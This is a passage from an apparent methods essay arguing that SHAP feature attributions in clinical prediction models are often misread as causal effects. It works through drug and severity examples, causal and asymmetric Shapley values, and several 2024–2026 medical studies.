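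They also advise analysts who are unsure about a feature to adjust for it, because failing to adjust tends to create false effects, while adjusting too much tends to hide real ones. In medicine, however, adjusting can also create false effects. The effect of age reversed in the kidney simulation because the data were restricted to people in hospital, and adjusting for admission in a wider population could produce the same false effect.

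### From predicted to preventable events

In the earlier hypoxaemia preprint, Lundberg and colleagues made the kind of inference that this article warns against. They noted that 20% of Prescience's predicted risk was based on drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control, and inferred that "a large portion of these predicted events may be preventable".

The 20% describes the model. In the drug example, the treatment-only model's predictions differ only because of treatment, which doctors control. Yet giving everyone the drug, which is the best possible use of it, would prevent only 3.8 of the 25.8 expected deaths, or 15%. Doctors who instead acted on the sign of the SHAP value would cause 18.2 extra deaths.

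To show that hypoxaemic events are preventable, the researchers would have to name a specific change, such as raising the volume of each breath by a set amount when the warning appears. They would then have to estimate how often the same patients would become hypoxaemic with and without that change, accounting for why the anaesthesiologist chose the original setting, and count any harm the change caused. A trial that randomly assigned the response to a warning would give the most convincing estimate.

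In the preprint's model, risk was higher when patients breathed gas with less than 40% oxygen, and Lundberg and colleagues suggested that the routine practice of giving about 30% might be harmful. Risk also rose at high oxygen levels, which they thought confounding could explain. Anaesthesiologists presumably give more oxygen to patients they are worried about, so a high level may be a sign of risk rather than a cause of it. It is reasonable to believe that extra oxygen helps and to doubt that it harms, but the reasons for reading one end of the curve as causal and the other as confounded come from physiology, not from the model.

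Review articles have since repeated the causal reading. The 2023 review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* says Prescience gives information on "the probable causes". The abstract of *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* credits SHAP with "identifying modifiable intraoperative targets".

### How common causal readings are

Nobody seems to have counted how often clinical papers treat SHAP values as causes. The closest evidence comes from business research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, 94% of which used SHAP. Of the papers reviewed, 75.4% interpreted the direction of a feature's influence, and the reviewers classed the interpretations in 42.5% as problematic. One typical claim was that positive SHAP values show a feature has a "facilitative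 effect" on the outcome.

That rate may not hold in medicine, because many business researchers use a model mainly to learn what drives sales or behaviour, while a clinical team may only want a good prediction. But causal language is common in medical research generally. *Position* (2024), a paper about causal methods in science, cites a count in which about 32% of some 38,000 observational studies listed in PubMed used direct causal language, mostly in their conclusions. In another count it cites, 60.3% of discussion sections contained recommendations for action, about twice the share in abstracts.

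*CLE-SH* (2024), a survey of SHAP in medical papers, found that 81.8% of the papers showed no dependence plots and that authors mostly used SHAP to rank features. Readers who see only a ranking can easily mistake it for a list of causes.

In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted live births from 7,773 egg retrieval cycles at a Chinese fertility centre. The woman's age and embryo quality had the largest mean absolute SHAP values. Fu and colleagues write that these values do not show that changing a feature would change the chance of a birth. They note that age and embryo quality are correlated, and that their quality score also depends on how many embryos the doctors transferred, so a higher score does not always mean a better embryo. Elsewhere, however, they use causal language themselves, writing that age "exerted a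 greater impact" on differences between patients.

Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, go much further. They studied 254 patients with bleeding deep in the brain, 56 of whom died or were left severely disabled. They use the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis" in their methods and describe a diagram of hypothesised pathways as "causal" in its caption. They write that a temperature above 37 °C and a body mass index above 30 "elevated the risk", and that a high coma score, which means the patient is more alert, "played a protective role". But a coma score only measures the patient's condition, so it cannot protect the patient. They also changed imaging features in a borderline patient's record, saw the predicted risk change, and took this as support for a hypothesis about the blood clot, but the test shows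 only that the model uses those features.

Luo and colleagues also state several times that SHAP does not establish causes and that their pathways are only hypotheses. Someone who looked only at the headings and figures could easily miss these warnings.

### Shapley values that use a causal diagram

Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the calculation. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value function as

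v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>) ]

This resembles the "interventional" formula behind marginal SHAP, but here the intervention changes the patient as well as the number entered into the model. If changing one feature would affect others in real life, the calculation includes those effects too.

For the severe patient on the drug, setting treatment does not change how severity is distributed in the population, so the average prediction is 11%. Setting severity changes who gets treated, so the average is 22%. The drug contributes 11 − 12.9 = −1.9 percentage points when it comes first and 20 − 22 = −2 when it comes second. Its causal Shapley value is the average of the two, −1.95.

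Asymmetric Shapley values instead use causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which features are added, keeping only those that put causes before their effects. They usually fill in absent features with the conditional expectation. Severity then always comes before the drug, and the drug gets a value of −2.

Both values have the right sign, but neither equals the drug's 20-point effect. They are calculated relative to severe patients under current practice, 90% of whom already get the drug and whose average risk is 22%. A doctor who wants to know what stopping the drug would do should compare this patient's risk with and without it, which can be done without dividing credit among features.

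These methods are more useful for distant causes. Heskes and colleagues point out that marginal values reflect only direct effects on the model's output, so they can leave out a root cause such as a genetic marker. Suppose a model uses blood pressure but not smoking. Both are measured in standard units, and a patient is one unit above average on each. Each unit of smoking raises blood pressure by 0.6 units, and the model adds 1 to its output for each unit of blood pressure.

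| Version | Smoking | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Causal | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The causal version splits the effect of smoking between the two features, while the asymmetric version gives all of it to smoking. Heskes and colleagues think the asymmetric version may be preferable when events have a clear order in time.

All this requires a causal diagram, or at least a partial order of the features. The analyst must also decide whether features with no known order affect one another or share a hidden cause. Even with a complete diagram, the available data may not be enough to estimate every effect. Carriero and colleagues object that such diagrams rarely exist for clinical models with many features.

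A mistake in the diagram can reverse the sign of an asymmetric value. If an analyst wrongly assumed that the drug affects severity, the drug's asymmetric value would change from −2 to +5.3, while its causal value would change only from −1.95 to −2.35. Heskes and colleagues also found that asymmetric values can jump when a causal link of zero strength is added to the diagram, even though the link doesn't change the data.

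A correct diagram still cannot repair a bad model. In the treatment-only model, the drug's causal Shapley value would remain +5.3, because it explains a prediction that is itself confounded. Do-Shapley values avoid this by replacing the model's output f(X) with the actual outcome Y:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>) ]

With treatment as the only feature to explain, the drug's value is now 11 − 12.9 = −1.9. These values describe the disease and its treatment instead of the model. But calculating them requires estimating what would happen under each intervention, and in this example that is impossible without data on severity.

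*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley's formula to measure how much each recorded feature contributes to the bias in a comparison between treated and untreated patients. In the drug example, the raw comparison shows an apparent harm of 10.6 points, but the drug's true average effect is a benefit of 11 points. The method would attribute the whole 21.6-point gap to severity. This could help researchers decide what to record in a future study, but the method assumes that the data already include every confounder.

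### SHAP as a source of hypotheses

The usual defence of SHAP in medical research is that it suggests ideas to test. Komatsu (2026), in *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, argues that reviewers should judge exploratory studies by whether their patterns are stable, reproducible and interpretable, rather than by predictive accuracy. He has in mind areas such as aortic disease, where doctors can rarely take tissue samples and may have no starting hypothesis. He accepts that SHAP values do not imply causes and that rankings can differ between models, so he recommends comparing several models, reporting bootstrap intervals for importance, and confirming findings in independent data. Carriero and colleagues also accept generating hypotheses as a legitimate use of SHAP.

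This is a reasonable defence, and it fits the hospital monitoring described earlier, where researchers traced each warning sign to a cause outside the model. But stability and reproducibility protect mainly against chance findings. The harmful-looking drug would get a positive SHAP value in every hospital where doctors give it to the sickest patients first, and a larger sample would make the result look more certain.

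A hypothesis from SHAP therefore needs to be tested by other methods. In the brain haemorrhage study, raised temperature went with higher predicted risk. Fever might worsen the injury, in which case cooling patients could help, or a worse injury might cause the fever. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* (2026) lists methods for such questions, including causal diagrams and target-trial emulation, in which researchers analyse existing records as if they were running a specified trial. A real trial that randomly assigned patients to fever control would give a more reliable answer.
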